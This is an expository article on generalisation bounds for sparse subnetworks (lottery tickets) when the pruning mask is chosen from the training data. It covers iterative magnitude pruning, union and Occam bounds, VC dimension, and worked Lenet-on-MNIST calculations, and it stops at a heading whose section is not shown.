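# Sparse subnetworks as hypothesis classes: generalisation bounds when the pruning mask is chosen from the data

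## What are lottery tickets, and what is a generalisation bound?

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples. Pruning sets some of them to zero and keeps them there, leaving a smaller network called a sparse subnetwork. Engineers have pruned networks since about 1990 to save storage and computation. Pruning gained a theoretical side when Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large network contains, before training, small subnetworks that could learn the task if trained alone.

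A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that a predictor's error on new data exceeds its error on the training data by no more than a stated amount. Bounds tend to be tighter when the learning procedure had fewer predictors to choose from. A network pruned from 266,000 weights to 10,000 may therefore have a tighter bound, depending on how the 10,000 weights to keep were chosen. They are usually chosen by training the large network on the same data.

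### Masks and pruning

Let the full network have p weights. A mask m is a string of p zeros and ones, with a 1 for each weight that stays and a 0 for each weight that goes. Applying the mask means multiplying position by position, an operation written m ⊙ θ, where θ is the list of weights. With four weights θ = (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −1.2) and the mask m = (1, 0, 0, 1), the pruned network runs on (0.8, 0, 0, −1.2). The number of ones is k, here 2. The density is ρ = k/p, here 50%, and the sparsity is 1 − ρ. (Readers who go to the original papers should take care: Frankle and Carbin use the word "sparsity" for the fraction of weights that remain.)

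A mask of this kind can remove any individual weight, so the pruning is called "unstructured". *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with structured pruning, which removes whole channels, blocks or layers. Structured pruning suits current hardware better, but most work on lottery tickets concerns unstructured pruning.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

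Well before 2018, engineers could remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights without hurting its accuracy. But when the resulting small networks were trained from scratch, they learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than the large network. This suggested that the extra weights were necessary for learning, even if they were useless afterwards.

Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis contradicts this. Suppose the full network starts from random initial weights θ₀ and reaches its lowest validation loss (its error measure on held-out examples) after j training steps, with test accuracy a. The hypothesis is that there is a mask m, with far fewer than p ones, such that the subnetwork that starts from m ⊙ θ₀ and trains with m fixed reaches its own lowest validation loss after j′ ≤ j steps, with test accuracy a′ ≥ a. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because its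 weights have "won the initialization lottery".

This is a claim about existence, and the evidence for it comes from a search procedure, iterative magnitude pruning (IMP):

1. Draw random initial weights θ₀ and start with a mask of all ones.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Among the weights still in place, take the smallest in absolute value, typically the bottom 20%, and set their mask entries to zero.
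4. Put every surviving weight back to its value in θ₀.
5. Return to step 2 with the new mask, and stop when the network is sparse enough.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so the density is about 21% after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen. One-shot pruning, a variant that needs less compute, trains the network once and then removes all the weights to be pruned in a single step. Frankle and Carbin found that it also produces winning tickets, but larger ones.

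Step 4 discards the weight values learned in training, so the mask is the only thing kept from the training runs.

### What Frankle and Carbin found

Frankle and Carbin experimented on six image classifiers. The smallest, Lenet-300-100, has three fully connected layers and classified handwritten digits from MNIST. The other five are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. They classified the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. The table lists the lowest density at which Frankle and Carbin still reported winning tickets for each network, and the number of weights this density implies.

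| Network | Task | Weights (p) | Lowest density (ρ) | Weights kept (k), roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet-300-100 | MNIST | 266,000 | 3.6% | 9,600 |
| Conv-2 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3 million | just above 2% | 86,000 |
| Conv-4 | CIFAR-10 | 2.4 million | just above 2% | 48,000 |
| Conv-6 | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | just above 2% | 34,000 |
| Resnet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 274,000 | 11.8%, with warmup | 32,000 |
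| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 1.5%, with warmup | 300,000 |

As Lenet was pruned to 21% density, it learned faster, reaching its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. Its test accuracy rose by just over 0.3 percentage points at 13.5% density and returned to the original level at 3.6%. The Conv networks gained more, between 3.3 and 3.5 points at best. By the end of training, nearly all of these networks, pruned or not, classified every training image correctly. The pruned ones therefore had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, which is the quantity a generalisation bound limits.

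One control experiment kept the mask but drew fresh random weights. These Lenet tickets began to lose accuracy at a density of 21.1%, while tickets with their original weights did so only at 2.9%. So the mask alone does not account for the result, at least at high sparsity. The mask is tied to the initial weights it came from, and later work supports this. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* that a ticket's mask works much better with a different random initialisation after a permutation that aligns the two networks.

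Frankle and Carbin obtained their masks "through heavy use of training data", and they conjectured that the structure of a ticket encodes a bias suited to the particular task. Such a bias is a plausible reason for tickets to generalise well. But because the mask depends on the training data, a generalisation bound cannot treat the mask as fixed in advance.

IMP found no winning tickets in the two deepest networks, Resnet-18 and VGG-19, at the standard learning rate (the size of the training steps). It succeeded after Frankle and Carbin added warmup, in which the learning rate rises from zero over the first 10,000 or 20,000 steps, though for Resnet-18 they also had to reduce the learning rate.

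### Rewinding to early weights

A simple change to step 4 removed most of this difficulty. Instead of resetting the surviving weights to their values before training, one can rewind them to their values at an early step of training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) compared the two choices on larger networks in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. With a reset to step 0, the pruned ResNet-20 (mislabelled "Resnet-18" in the 2018 paper) ended 3.2 points below the full network at a density of 16.8%, no better than a subnetwork with a randomly placed mask. With rewinding to about step 500, less than 1% of the way through training, the pruned network matched the full one. The same happened with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, when they rewound to about 5% of the way through.

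Their explanation is based on how stable training is to the random order of the examples. Because of this order, two copies of one network trained on the same data usually finish with different weights. Frankle and colleagues trained such pairs and measured the error of the networks on the straight line between their final weights. If the error stays flat along the line, both copies have reached the same region of low error despite the different orders. At the extreme sparsities they studied, IMP subnetworks matched the full network only when they were stable in this sense. Small networks are stable from initialisation, while large ones become stable early in training.

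The same experiments compare IMP masks with random ones. For ResNet-20, a random mask is good enough if at least 80% of the weights remain, whereas IMP masks work down to 13.4%. For VGG-16, the two thresholds are 16.8% and 1.2%. The choice of mask matters between these thresholds.

Frankle and colleagues call a subnetwork that starts from the weights at step 500 "matching", because strictly speaking a "winning ticket" must start from the initial weights. Later usage is looser. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), for instance, also applies "winning ticket" to rewound subnetworks.

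### Where the hypothesis stands

A winning ticket becomes accurate only after training from its early weights. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "supermask" for a mask that makes a network perform far better than chance while every kept weight stays at its random initial value, so only the mask is learned.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) judge in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that experiments and theory together strongly support the lottery ticket hypothesis. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) have since found winning tickets in Bayesian networks, where each weight is a probability distribution instead of a number, though with some loss at very high sparsity (*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*).

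The original hope was to find the ticket first and train only that, but IMP finds it by training the large network repeatedly. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, report that IMP with rewinding needed 3,058 passes through the training data for a ResNet-20 at a density of 1.44%. Their own search method needed 320 passes and came within a point of the same accuracy, but it also uses the data to choose the mask. Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that lottery tickets have not become a practical method, and add that present hardware may not turn this kind of sparsity into faster training. They quote Frankle, who said in 2023 that people should no longer work on lottery tickets as a research area, although the lottery ticket paper still held lessons for how to do science.

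The term "lottery ticket" is now also used in settings where it means something different. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) fine-tuned small language models by reinforcement learning and found that training a random 1% of the weights worked as well as training all of them. The other 99% kept their pretrained values instead of being set to zero, so the resulting network is not sparse and its size, measured by the number of nonzero weights, is unchanged.

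IMP finds tickets that do well on test data. The question for generalisation theory is what anyone could have guaranteed about that performance from the training data alone. How much computation the search took doesn't matter for this question.

### Risk, gap and the bound for a single predictor

Suppose that all examples come independently from one unknown distribution, and that the training set D contains n of them. A predictor f assigns a label to each input. Its true risk R(f) is the probability that it mislabels a new example. Its training risk r(f) is the fraction of D that it mislabels. We can compute r(f) from D, but not R(f), because it depends on the unknown distribution. The generalisation gap is R(f) − r(f).

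The simplest bound on the gap applies to a single predictor f chosen before the training set is drawn. Each training example is then like a toss of the same biased coin, which comes up "error" with probability R(f), and r(f) is the share of errors in n tosses. So r(f) should be close to R(f), and *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) bounds the difference in a few lines.

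The starting point is Hoeffding's inequality. For errors scored as 0 or 1 and any t > 0, it limits the average of exp(t·n·(R(f) − r(f))), taken over all the training sets one might have drawn, to at most exp(n·t²/8). Markov's inequality, by which a positive quantity rarely exceeds its own average many times over, converts this into a statement about probability:

P( R(f) − r(f) > s ) ≤ exp( n·t²/8 − n·t·s ).

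The left side does not contain t, so one may pick the t that makes the right side smallest. That is t = 4s, and it gives exp(−2·n·s²). Call this failure probability δ and solve for s. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

R(f) ≤ r(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.005. So if a predictor fixed in advance mislabels 2% of those images, its true risk is at most 2.5%, with 95% confidence.

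The formula does not depend on the number of weights. A network with 20 million weights gets the same half a percentage point as a network with ten, provided that nobody used D to set them. A held-out test set therefore gives a trustworthy estimate for networks of any size, because the test images played no part in training. Size matters only because training uses the data to choose the weights. Alquier warns that the inequality holds for a single predictor fixed at the outset and does not carry over to a predictor that is a function of the data, such as a trained network.

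### Classes of predictors, and measures of information

Learning theory accounts for the choice of predictor by using the hypothesis class, the set of predictors from which a learning procedure may choose. For Lenet-300-100, the class contains every network with that layout, one for each possible setting of the 266,000 weights. The single-predictor bound covers the case where the class has only one member.

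Three quantities from information theory measure how much choice went into the mask. The network with four weights illustrates them. If pruning keeps exactly two weights, there are six possible masks.

The entropy of a random mask, H(m) = Σ P(m) log₂(1/P(m)) summed over all masks, measures the uncertainty about which mask is drawn. If the six masks are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. An efficient code that encodes many such masks together needs about that many yes-or-no answers per mask on average. Bounds like Hoeffding's use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, so we multiply a length in bits by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 before using it in them. Here 2.58 bits become 1.79 nats.

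The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution Q is from another, P. Its formula is KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(m) log₂(Q(m)/P(m)), which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If P is uniform over the six masks and Q is uniform over two of them, the divergence is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits or 1.10 nats. The order of Q and P matters. Swapping them here makes the divergence infinite, because four masks have positive probability under P but zero probability under Q.

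Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a mask and a training set it is I(m; D) = H(m) − H(m | D), where the last term is the average entropy of the mask that remains once D is known. If every training set narrows six equally likely masks down to two equally likely ones, one bit of uncertainty remains out of 2.58, and the mutual information is 1.58 bits. A mask chosen by rolling a die, without using the data, has zero mutual information with D. The six-mask result agrees with the KL example because mutual information is the average KL divergence between the distribution of masks given D and the overall distribution of masks, as *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) makes explicit.

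### A ticket as a pair

Papers on lottery tickets, including the survey by Liu and colleagues, usually describe a ticket as a mask together with initial weights, because the experiments are about where training starts. A generalisation bound is about the predictor that training produces, so Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, describe a pruned network as a pair (m, w), where m is the mask and w the weights, with wᵢ = 0 wherever mᵢ = 0.

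Fix the mask and let only the kept weights vary, and the result is the fixed-mask class

F_m = { f_(m,w) : wᵢ = 0 wherever mᵢ = 0 }.

This is a small class in the ordinary sense. For Lenet at a density of 3.6% it has about 9,600 adjustable numbers in place of 266,000. But a procedure that is free to pick its mask is not confined to any one such class. It chooses from the union over all masks,

F = ⋃ F_m, with m ranging over {0, 1}ᵖ.

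That union covers 2ᵖ masks, including the mask of all ones, so F is as large as the class of the unpruned network. Restricting the union to masks with exactly k ones removes the dense networks but still leaves a separate k-dimensional class for each placement of the ones. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat pruning as two choices, first of a function class and then of a function within it. IMP uses the training set D for both.

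## Why does choosing the mask from the data weaken the guarantee?

The bound for a single predictor treats the training errors as independent coin tosses with mean R(f). If f depends on the training set, the errors may no longer be independent, and their mean may no longer be R(f). Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with finite hypothesis classes*, notes that independence is lost because the choice of predictor depends on every example, so its error on one example is tied to its error on the others.

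Two masks are enough to show both failures. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, 0 or 1, and one mask gives a network that always answers 0 while the other gives a network that always answers 1. Both have a true risk of 50%. We draw two training examples and keep the mask that makes fewer errors, choosing at random if they tie. Half the time the two labels agree, and the chosen mask makes no errors. Otherwise it makes exactly one. Its average training risk is therefore 25%, although its true risk is 50%. Its errors are also not independent. It mislabels each example with probability 1/4 but never mislabels both, whereas with independent errors it would mislabel both with probability 1/16.

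Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each of the two masks separately, but not for whichever mask did better, because which mask that is depends on the training set.

### Before the data, on other data, or on the same data

If the mask is fixed before the data are seen, training selects only from the fixed-mask class F_m. An ordinary bound for a class with k parameters then applies, with no extra term for the choice of mask. Random masks meet this condition. Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz (2022), in *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse*, report that randomly masked networks can often compete with dense networks and lottery tickets, but do worse at higher sparsity.

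A mask chosen on separate data is as safe as one fixed in advance. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, treat the two cases alike because in both the choice is independent of the data that produce the final estimate. A small separate set may be enough. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, scored each weight of an untrained network by how strongly the loss responds to it, kept the highest-scoring weights, and only then trained the network. For MNIST, they computed the scores from 100 training images. Lenet-300-100 with 2% of its weights then reached an error of 2.4%, against 1.7% for the full network. If they had set those 100 images aside, a bound computed on the other 54,000 or so could have treated the mask as fixed.

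Separate data used to choose the mask cannot also be used to evaluate the pruned network. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated this kind of reuse. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes of pure noise and a random label. They discarded every attribute whose correlation with the label was weak in either set or differed in sign between the two. From the rest they kept the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and the classifier took a vote among these, each with weight +1 or −1. The choice of 500 attributes out of 10,000 is a mask. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The held-out score was too high because they had used the held-out set to choose the attributes. Cross-validation, which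 rotates the roles of the subsets, would not have fixed this.

IMP chooses its mask on the same data that train the final weights, so neither safe case covers it.

### The best of a million masks

A calculation shows how much selection alone can distort the training accuracy. Suppose a network has fixed weights, so that each mask gives exactly one predictor, and there are N = 2²⁰ masks, a little over a million. The training set has n = 1,000 examples with random binary labels, and different masks give independent guesses. Every mask then has a true accuracy of 50%.

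Let G be the largest gap R(f) − r(f) among the N masks. The quantity exp(t·n·G) is one of the N terms exp(t·n·(R(f) − r(f))), so it is no larger than their sum. Hoeffding's inequality limits the average of each term to exp(n·t²/8), which limits the average of exp(t·n·G) to N·exp(n·t²/8). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, so taking logarithms and dividing by t·n gives

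average of G ≤ ln N / (t·n) + t/8.

The right side is smallest at t = √(8·ln N / n), where it equals √(ln N / (2n)). For N = 2²⁰ masks, ln N = 20 × ln 2 ≈ 13.9, so with n = 1,000 the limit is √(13.9/2,000) ≈ 0.083. The best mask's training accuracy is therefore at most 58.3% on average. A normal approximation gives an average of about 57.7%. Russo and Zou note that a bound of this form becomes nearly exact for the largest of many independent Gaussian variables.

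Suppose we treat the winning mask as if it had been fixed in advance. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the single-predictor bound allows a gap of 3.9 points, so it would certify a true accuracy of at least 53.8%, even though the true accuracy is 50%. The bound is correct for each mask taken alone, since fewer than 1% of masks would violate it by chance. But with a million masks, that is more than 7,000 violations, and the search picks the mask whose accuracy is most inflated by chance.

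The bound depends on the number of masks only through its logarithm, so squaring that number from 2²⁰ to 2⁴⁰ raises the limit from 8.3 to 11.8 points. But a network with p weights has 2ᵖ masks, so in a union bound over all of them that logarithm is p bits.

The limit holds even if the masks' guesses are not independent, but the best mask comes close to it only if the guesses are nearly independent. In a real network, two masks that differ in one weight give almost the same predictions, so searching a million such masks gains less. The gain also shrinks if the data only partly determine the choice of mask. Under a formula of Russo and Zou, picking at random among the 1,024 best masks instead of taking the best lowers the limit to 5.9 points. If one mask is far better than the rest, the search will select it on nearly every training set, and selection barely weakens the guarantee. Mutual-information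 bounds make the mask's dependence on the data precise.

### A sparse network that memorises

With enough masks to choose from, selection can raise the training accuracy to 100%. Kumar and colleagues describe a network that memorises the whole training set through its mask alone.

The inputs are random points in d dimensions, scaled so that their length is close to 1, and each of the n training inputs has a random label, +1 or −1. The network has one very wide hidden layer. Unit j has a random weight vector wⱼ, and the network computes

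f(x) = Σ mⱼ · aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x − 0.8).

Here aⱼ is a fixed output weight and mⱼ is the mask entry that keeps or removes unit j. None of the weights are trained. Unit j fires, meaning its output is above zero, only if wⱼ·x exceeds 0.8.

In high dimensions, independent random points are nearly perpendicular, so xᵢ·xⱼ is close to 0 for two different training inputs, while xᵢ·xᵢ is close to 1. If the number of hidden units is exponentially large, every training input xᵢ has a unit whose weight vector lies within 1% of it. The product of that vector with xᵢ is between 0.9 and 1.1, which is above the threshold, and its product with any other training input is at most 0.1. The unit therefore fires on xᵢ and on no other training example.

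The mask keeps one such unit for each of the n training inputs. Kumar and colleagues leave the output weights aⱼ unspecified, but random signs are enough. For each input, a wide enough layer has a matching unit with aⱼ = +1 and another with aⱼ = −1, and the mask keeps the one whose sign matches the label. The network then labels every training example correctly. On a new input, almost certainly none of the kept units fires, so the output is zero and the accuracy is 50%, as it would be for any predictor when the labels are random.

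The mask can do this because it holds a great deal of information. The position of the unit that matches xᵢ gives the location of xᵢ to within about 1%. Specifying each of the d coordinates of xᵢ to that precision takes about log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so the mask holds on the order of d bits per example. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, that would be about 5,200 bits, plus one for the label.

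Keeping only a few weights does not by itself prevent memorising, because the positions of the ones in the mask can store the data instead. Kumar and colleagues do not count the d incoming weights of each kept unit, because those weights were drawn before the data and are the same for every mask. Including them would bring the total to about n·d numbers, the same order as the information in the mask.

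No real network is wide enough for this construction. Kumar and colleagues show that fitting the noise smoothly (so that small changes in the input change the output only moderately) with s nonzero weights requires a total number of parameters exponential in n·d/s. With one kept weight per example and d = 50, that is about e⁵⁰ ≈ 5 × 10²¹ parameters, if the unknown constant in the exponent is 1. The construction therefore proves that sparse memorising is possible, but it doesn't show that IMP does it. Without the smoothness requirement, far fewer parameters are needed. If each mask's predictions were independent random guesses at the n binary labels, we would expect one of 2ⁿ masks to get every label right, and a network with n weights already has 2ⁿ masks.

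Lee and colleagues showed that one fixed-mask class is too small to memorise MNIST with shuffled labels. They pruned LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 431,000 weights, to 1% of its weights and trained it on the shuffled labels. The full network fitted these labels, but the pruned one could not. This is consistent with a bit count, since 4,300 weights of 32 bits each hold about 138,000 bits, while 54,000 random labels from ten classes need about 179,000. The mask was chosen using the true labels, so it could not store information about the shuffled ones. The experiment therefore does not test a mask chosen using the shuffled labels, and it does not show that the guarantee survives such a choice, though it may seem to.

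### Why brute-force search is no escape

Kumar and colleagues argue that testing every mask on the training data and keeping the best makes the chosen mask highly dependent on the data, even if no weights are trained. The masks can all be listed in advance, but the data still determines which one is kept. The million-mask calculation is a search of this kind. Training the full network differs from such a search mainly in being faster.

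IMP tries only about fifteen masks on the way to a density of 3.5%, but the data determine which fifteen, so the count has to include every mask to which some training set could have led. Russo and Zou illustrate the point with an analyst called Bob, who has measurements of 2,000 genes and three possible measures of weight change. After looking at some plots, Bob settles on one measure, drops half the genes, computes 1,000 correlations and reports the largest. Russo and Zou count 6,000 candidates, not 1,000, because with other data Bob might have reported any of them. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) gives an example in which correcting only for the tests actually run fails badly, because the last hypothesis was built from the results of the earlier ones.

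### The same problem in regression

Statisticians have long known this problem from variable selection. Choosing which of p variables a linear regression uses to predict a response amounts to choosing a mask on p coefficients. In a simulation published in 1983, David Freedman generated a response unrelated to any of the variables, picked the variables that looked significant, and refitted the regression to the same data. As Dwork and colleagues recount, relationships that did not exist appeared significant in the second fit. In a later version of the simulation, described in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010) fitted regressions on all 2²⁰ subsets of 20 noise variables, using 40 observations.

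*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) measures how much searching for a subset of variables adds to a fitting procedure's degrees of freedom, or effective number of parameters. Degrees of freedom are proportional to the expected difference between the procedure's squared error on new responses and on the training responses. If the variables are fixed in advance, fitting k coefficients by least squares uses k degrees of freedom. In a small simulation with ten variables, choosing the best subset used about nine, although the subset had slightly fewer than three variables on average. With 100 variables and no signal, the search can add nearly 50 degrees of freedom to those of the kept coefficients.

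Selecting variables from the data does not always use more degrees of freedom than the number of variables kept. When ten of the 100 variables had very strong effects, a search that kept ten found the same ten every time and used almost no extra degrees of freedom. The lasso, which selects variables and also shrinks their coefficients towards zero, has degrees of freedom equal to the average number of variables it keeps, because the shrinkage exactly offsets what the search adds.

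Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, trace the general difficulty of inference after selection to the randomness of a model selected from the data, which classical theory ignores. They widen the confidence intervals until they hold for all possible submodels at once, however the analyst chose among them. Work on corrections for selection continues with *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025), which deals with analysts who examine individual coefficients only after an overall test has found that some effect exists.

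## How much does a mask cost if every possible mask is counted?

A bound that holds for all masks at once also holds for the mask that training picks, however training picks it. To prove such a bound, the only thing we need to know about IMP is how many masks it could have returned.

### Bounding every predictor at once

Take a finite class of N predictors, listed before anyone sees the data. For each of them, the probability that its generalisation gap exceeds s is at most exp(−2·n·s²). The probability that at least one of N events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So the probability that any predictor in the class has a gap above s is at most N·exp(−2·n·s²). Set this equal to δ and solve for s. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

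R(f) ≤ r(f) + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

For the search over 2²⁰ masks with 1,000 random labels, this bound allows a gap of 9.2 points at 95% confidence, compared with 3.9 for the single-predictor bound. For a winning mask with 57.7% training accuracy, it guarantees a true accuracy of at least 48.5%, which is consistent with the actual value of 50%.

The finite bound treats all N predictors alike and fails for an infinite list. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, proves a weighted version without these limits. Before seeing the data, give each predictor f a prior probability P(f), so that the total is at most 1. Then allow f a failure probability of P(f)·δ instead of an equal share. Hoeffding's inequality achieves this if the gap s(f) allowed to f satisfies exp(−2·n·s(f)²) = P(f)·δ. The failure probabilities still add up to at most δ, so with probability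 at least 1 − δ, every f satisfies

R(f) ≤ r(f) + √( (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

If P(f) = 1/N for every predictor, the weighted bound reduces to the finite bound. The weighted form is often called the Occam bound, because a natural prior favours predictors with short descriptions. Suppose a code fixed in advance describes f in b bits, and no codeword is a prefix of another. Then P(f) = 2⁻ᵇ is a valid prior, and ln(1/P(f)) is b·ln 2, the description length in nats.

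Wilson stresses that the prior need not be correct or be used in training. A badly chosen prior loosens the bound but does not make it false. The only condition is that the prior must not depend on the training data.

### Counting masks

The number of masks that keep k of p weights is "p choose k", or p!/(k!·(p − k)!). A prior gives a convenient estimate of its logarithm. Let the prior keep each weight independently with probability ρ = k/p. A mask with k ones then has probability ρᵏ·(1 − ρ)ᵖ⁻ᵏ, and its description length in bits is

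log₂(1/P(m)) = p·[ ρ·log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ)·log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) ].

The expression in square brackets is the binary entropy h(ρ), the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability ρ. All masks with k ones have the same probability under this prior, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. There are therefore at most 2 to the power p·h(ρ) of them. The estimate is very close. For Lenet-300-100 at a density of 3.6%, it exceeds the exact logarithm by 8 bits in 59,500. (Kumar and colleagues print the formula without the factor p on its second term, which would lower the Lenet figure to 46,000.)

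Dividing the total by k gives h(ρ)/ρ bits per kept weight, which is 2 bits at a density of 50%, 6.2 bits at 3.6% and 8.1 bits at 1%. At low density this is close to log₂(1/ρ) + 1.44, so halving the density adds about one bit per kept weight. The total still falls, because there are half as many weights to locate.

This count assumes k is known in advance. If the data also determine k, one can divide the prior equally among all p + 1 possible sizes. For Lenet this adds log₂ 266,201, or about 18 bits.

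### A worked example: Lenet-300-100 on MNIST

For MNIST images, LeNet has 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 266,200 weights, excluding biases (the constants added at each unit). Suppose each kept weight takes one of 32 values fixed in advance, so it needs 5 bits to encode. With n = 60,000 training images, the bound gives the following:

| Density (ρ) | Kept weights (k) | Mask, bits | Weight values, bits | Mask's share of total | Bound on the gap |
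|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 266,200 | 0 | 1,331,000 | 0% | 2.77 |
| 50% | 133,100 | 266,200 | 665,500 | 29% | 2.32 |
| 10% | 26,620 | 124,800 | 133,100 | 48% | 1.22 |
| 3.6% | 9,583 | 59,500 | 47,900 | 55% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 2,662 | 21,500 | 13,300 | 62% | 0.45 |

At a density of 3.6%, where Frankle and Carbin still found winning tickets, the mask and the values together take about 107,400 bits, or 74,500 nats. Dividing by 2n = 120,000 gives 0.62, whose square root is 0.79. The confidence term ln(1/δ) is only 3 nats for δ = 0.05 and makes no visible difference.

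The mask alone would add 0.59 to the bound on the gap, and the weight values alone would add 0.53. Every mask can go with every setting of the kept weights, so the numbers of possibilities multiply and their logarithms add. The bound takes the square root of that sum, which gives √(0.59² + 0.53²) ≈ 0.79. Choosing the mask from the data therefore raises the bound from 0.53 to 0.79, an increase of 0.26 rather than 0.59.

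How much the mask matters depends on how precisely the weights are stored. At 32 bits per weight, the values take 306,700 bits and the mask makes up only 16% of the total. The bound is 1.45, compared with 1.33 for a mask fixed in advance.

Light pruning makes the description longer than that of the dense network. With 5-bit values, pruning has to remove about 8% of the weights before it saves more bits than the list of removed positions takes up.

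A bound of 0.79 is still a poor guarantee. It means that a pruned network with no training errors mislabels at most 79% of new digits. Random guessing mislabels 90%, so the bound is not strictly vacuous, but the true error is about 2%. The bound can instead use the measured compressed size of a real network, which may be smaller than 107,400 bits.

### Weights that are real numbers

The example needed an assumption about how many values a weight can take. Wilson points out that every network on a computer has finitely many possible weight settings, so in principle the finite bound always applies. But the size of the bound then depends on the number format. A standard way to avoid this dependence is to count the different labellings a class can produce on a set of inputs, instead of its predictors.

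A class shatters a set of inputs if its members produce every possible labelling of them with 0s and 1s. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. One example is the class of predictors that output 1 when a number x exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. There are infinitely many thresholds, but on m points they produce only m + 1 labellings. The class shatters any single point but no pair, because no threshold gives the smaller number a 1 and the larger a 0. Its VC dimension is therefore 1.

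Wilson notes that for a class of VC dimension d, the gap is at most of order √(d·log n / n). Here d·log n replaces ln N, and the bound is uninformative once d is as large as n.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, bounded the VC dimension of networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network with W parameters in L layers has VC dimension at most of order W·L·log W, and some networks reach order W·L·log(W/L). The upper bound holds however the units are connected, so it covers the class defined by a single fixed mask, where W is k plus the number of biases.

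For a version of the pruned Lenet with one output instead of ten, the explicit formula of Bartlett and colleagues gives a VC dimension bound of roughly 450,000, more than seven times the number of training images. The VC guarantee is therefore vacuous even for a mask fixed in advance. Using 5-bit weights gave a much better bound.

### The union of fixed-mask classes

Now let the data choose among N masks. If the union of the N fixed-mask classes shatters m points, it produces all 2ᵐ labellings of them. Let Π(m) be the largest number of labellings that any one of the classes can produce on m points. Then 2ᵐ ≤ N·Π(m), and taking logarithms gives

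m ≤ log₂ N + log₂ Π(m).

As in the finite case, choosing the mask adds the logarithm of the number of masks. *Conditional Sparse Linear Regression* (2016) uses the result that a union of N classes, each of VC dimension d, has VC dimension at most of order d·log d + log N. When N is "p choose k", log N is of order k·log(p/k). For Lenet, this term is again 59,500 bits, which is small compared with 450,000.

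In a very wide network, most of these masks are redundant. *Deep learning with missing data* (2025) bounds the VC dimension of all ReLU networks that have at most s nonzero parameters, wherever those parameters sit. With L hidden layers and p₀ inputs, the bound is

6·s·(L + 1)·log₂(3s) + 2·s·log₂(2p₀).

The total number of weights does not appear in the bound. A network with s nonzero parameters can use at most s units in any hidden layer, and renumbering hidden units does not change what the network computes, so we can shrink every hidden layer to s units before counting masks. We cannot shrink the input layer this way because each input has its own meaning, which is why the bound contains log₂(2p₀). Unless the number of inputs is enormous, the bound has the same order as the one for a single fixed mask.

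Renumbering LeNet's 300 and 100 hidden units gives 300! × 100! copies of the same network. Counting these copies as one saves at most 2,600 of the 107,400 bits because LeNet's layers are narrow.

Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, bound the generalisation gap without using the VC dimension. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound is of order √(L·k/n) for k nonzero weights in any positions. The proof replaces each sparse weight matrix with a nearby member of a finite grid and counts the grid's members. The matrix size and the grid's precision both appear inside the logarithm, so one logarithmic term per kept weight accounts for both its position and its value.

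The bound improves on those that count all weights, but Nong and Ledent say that it remains vacuous for large, deep networks. It is also vacuous for LeNet, because its main term exceeds 50 for the ticket at 3.6% density and the generalisation gap cannot exceed 1. This calculation uses Nong and Ledent's explicit constants and sets the factor for weight norms and classification margin to 1.

### Can a better argument remove the logarithm?

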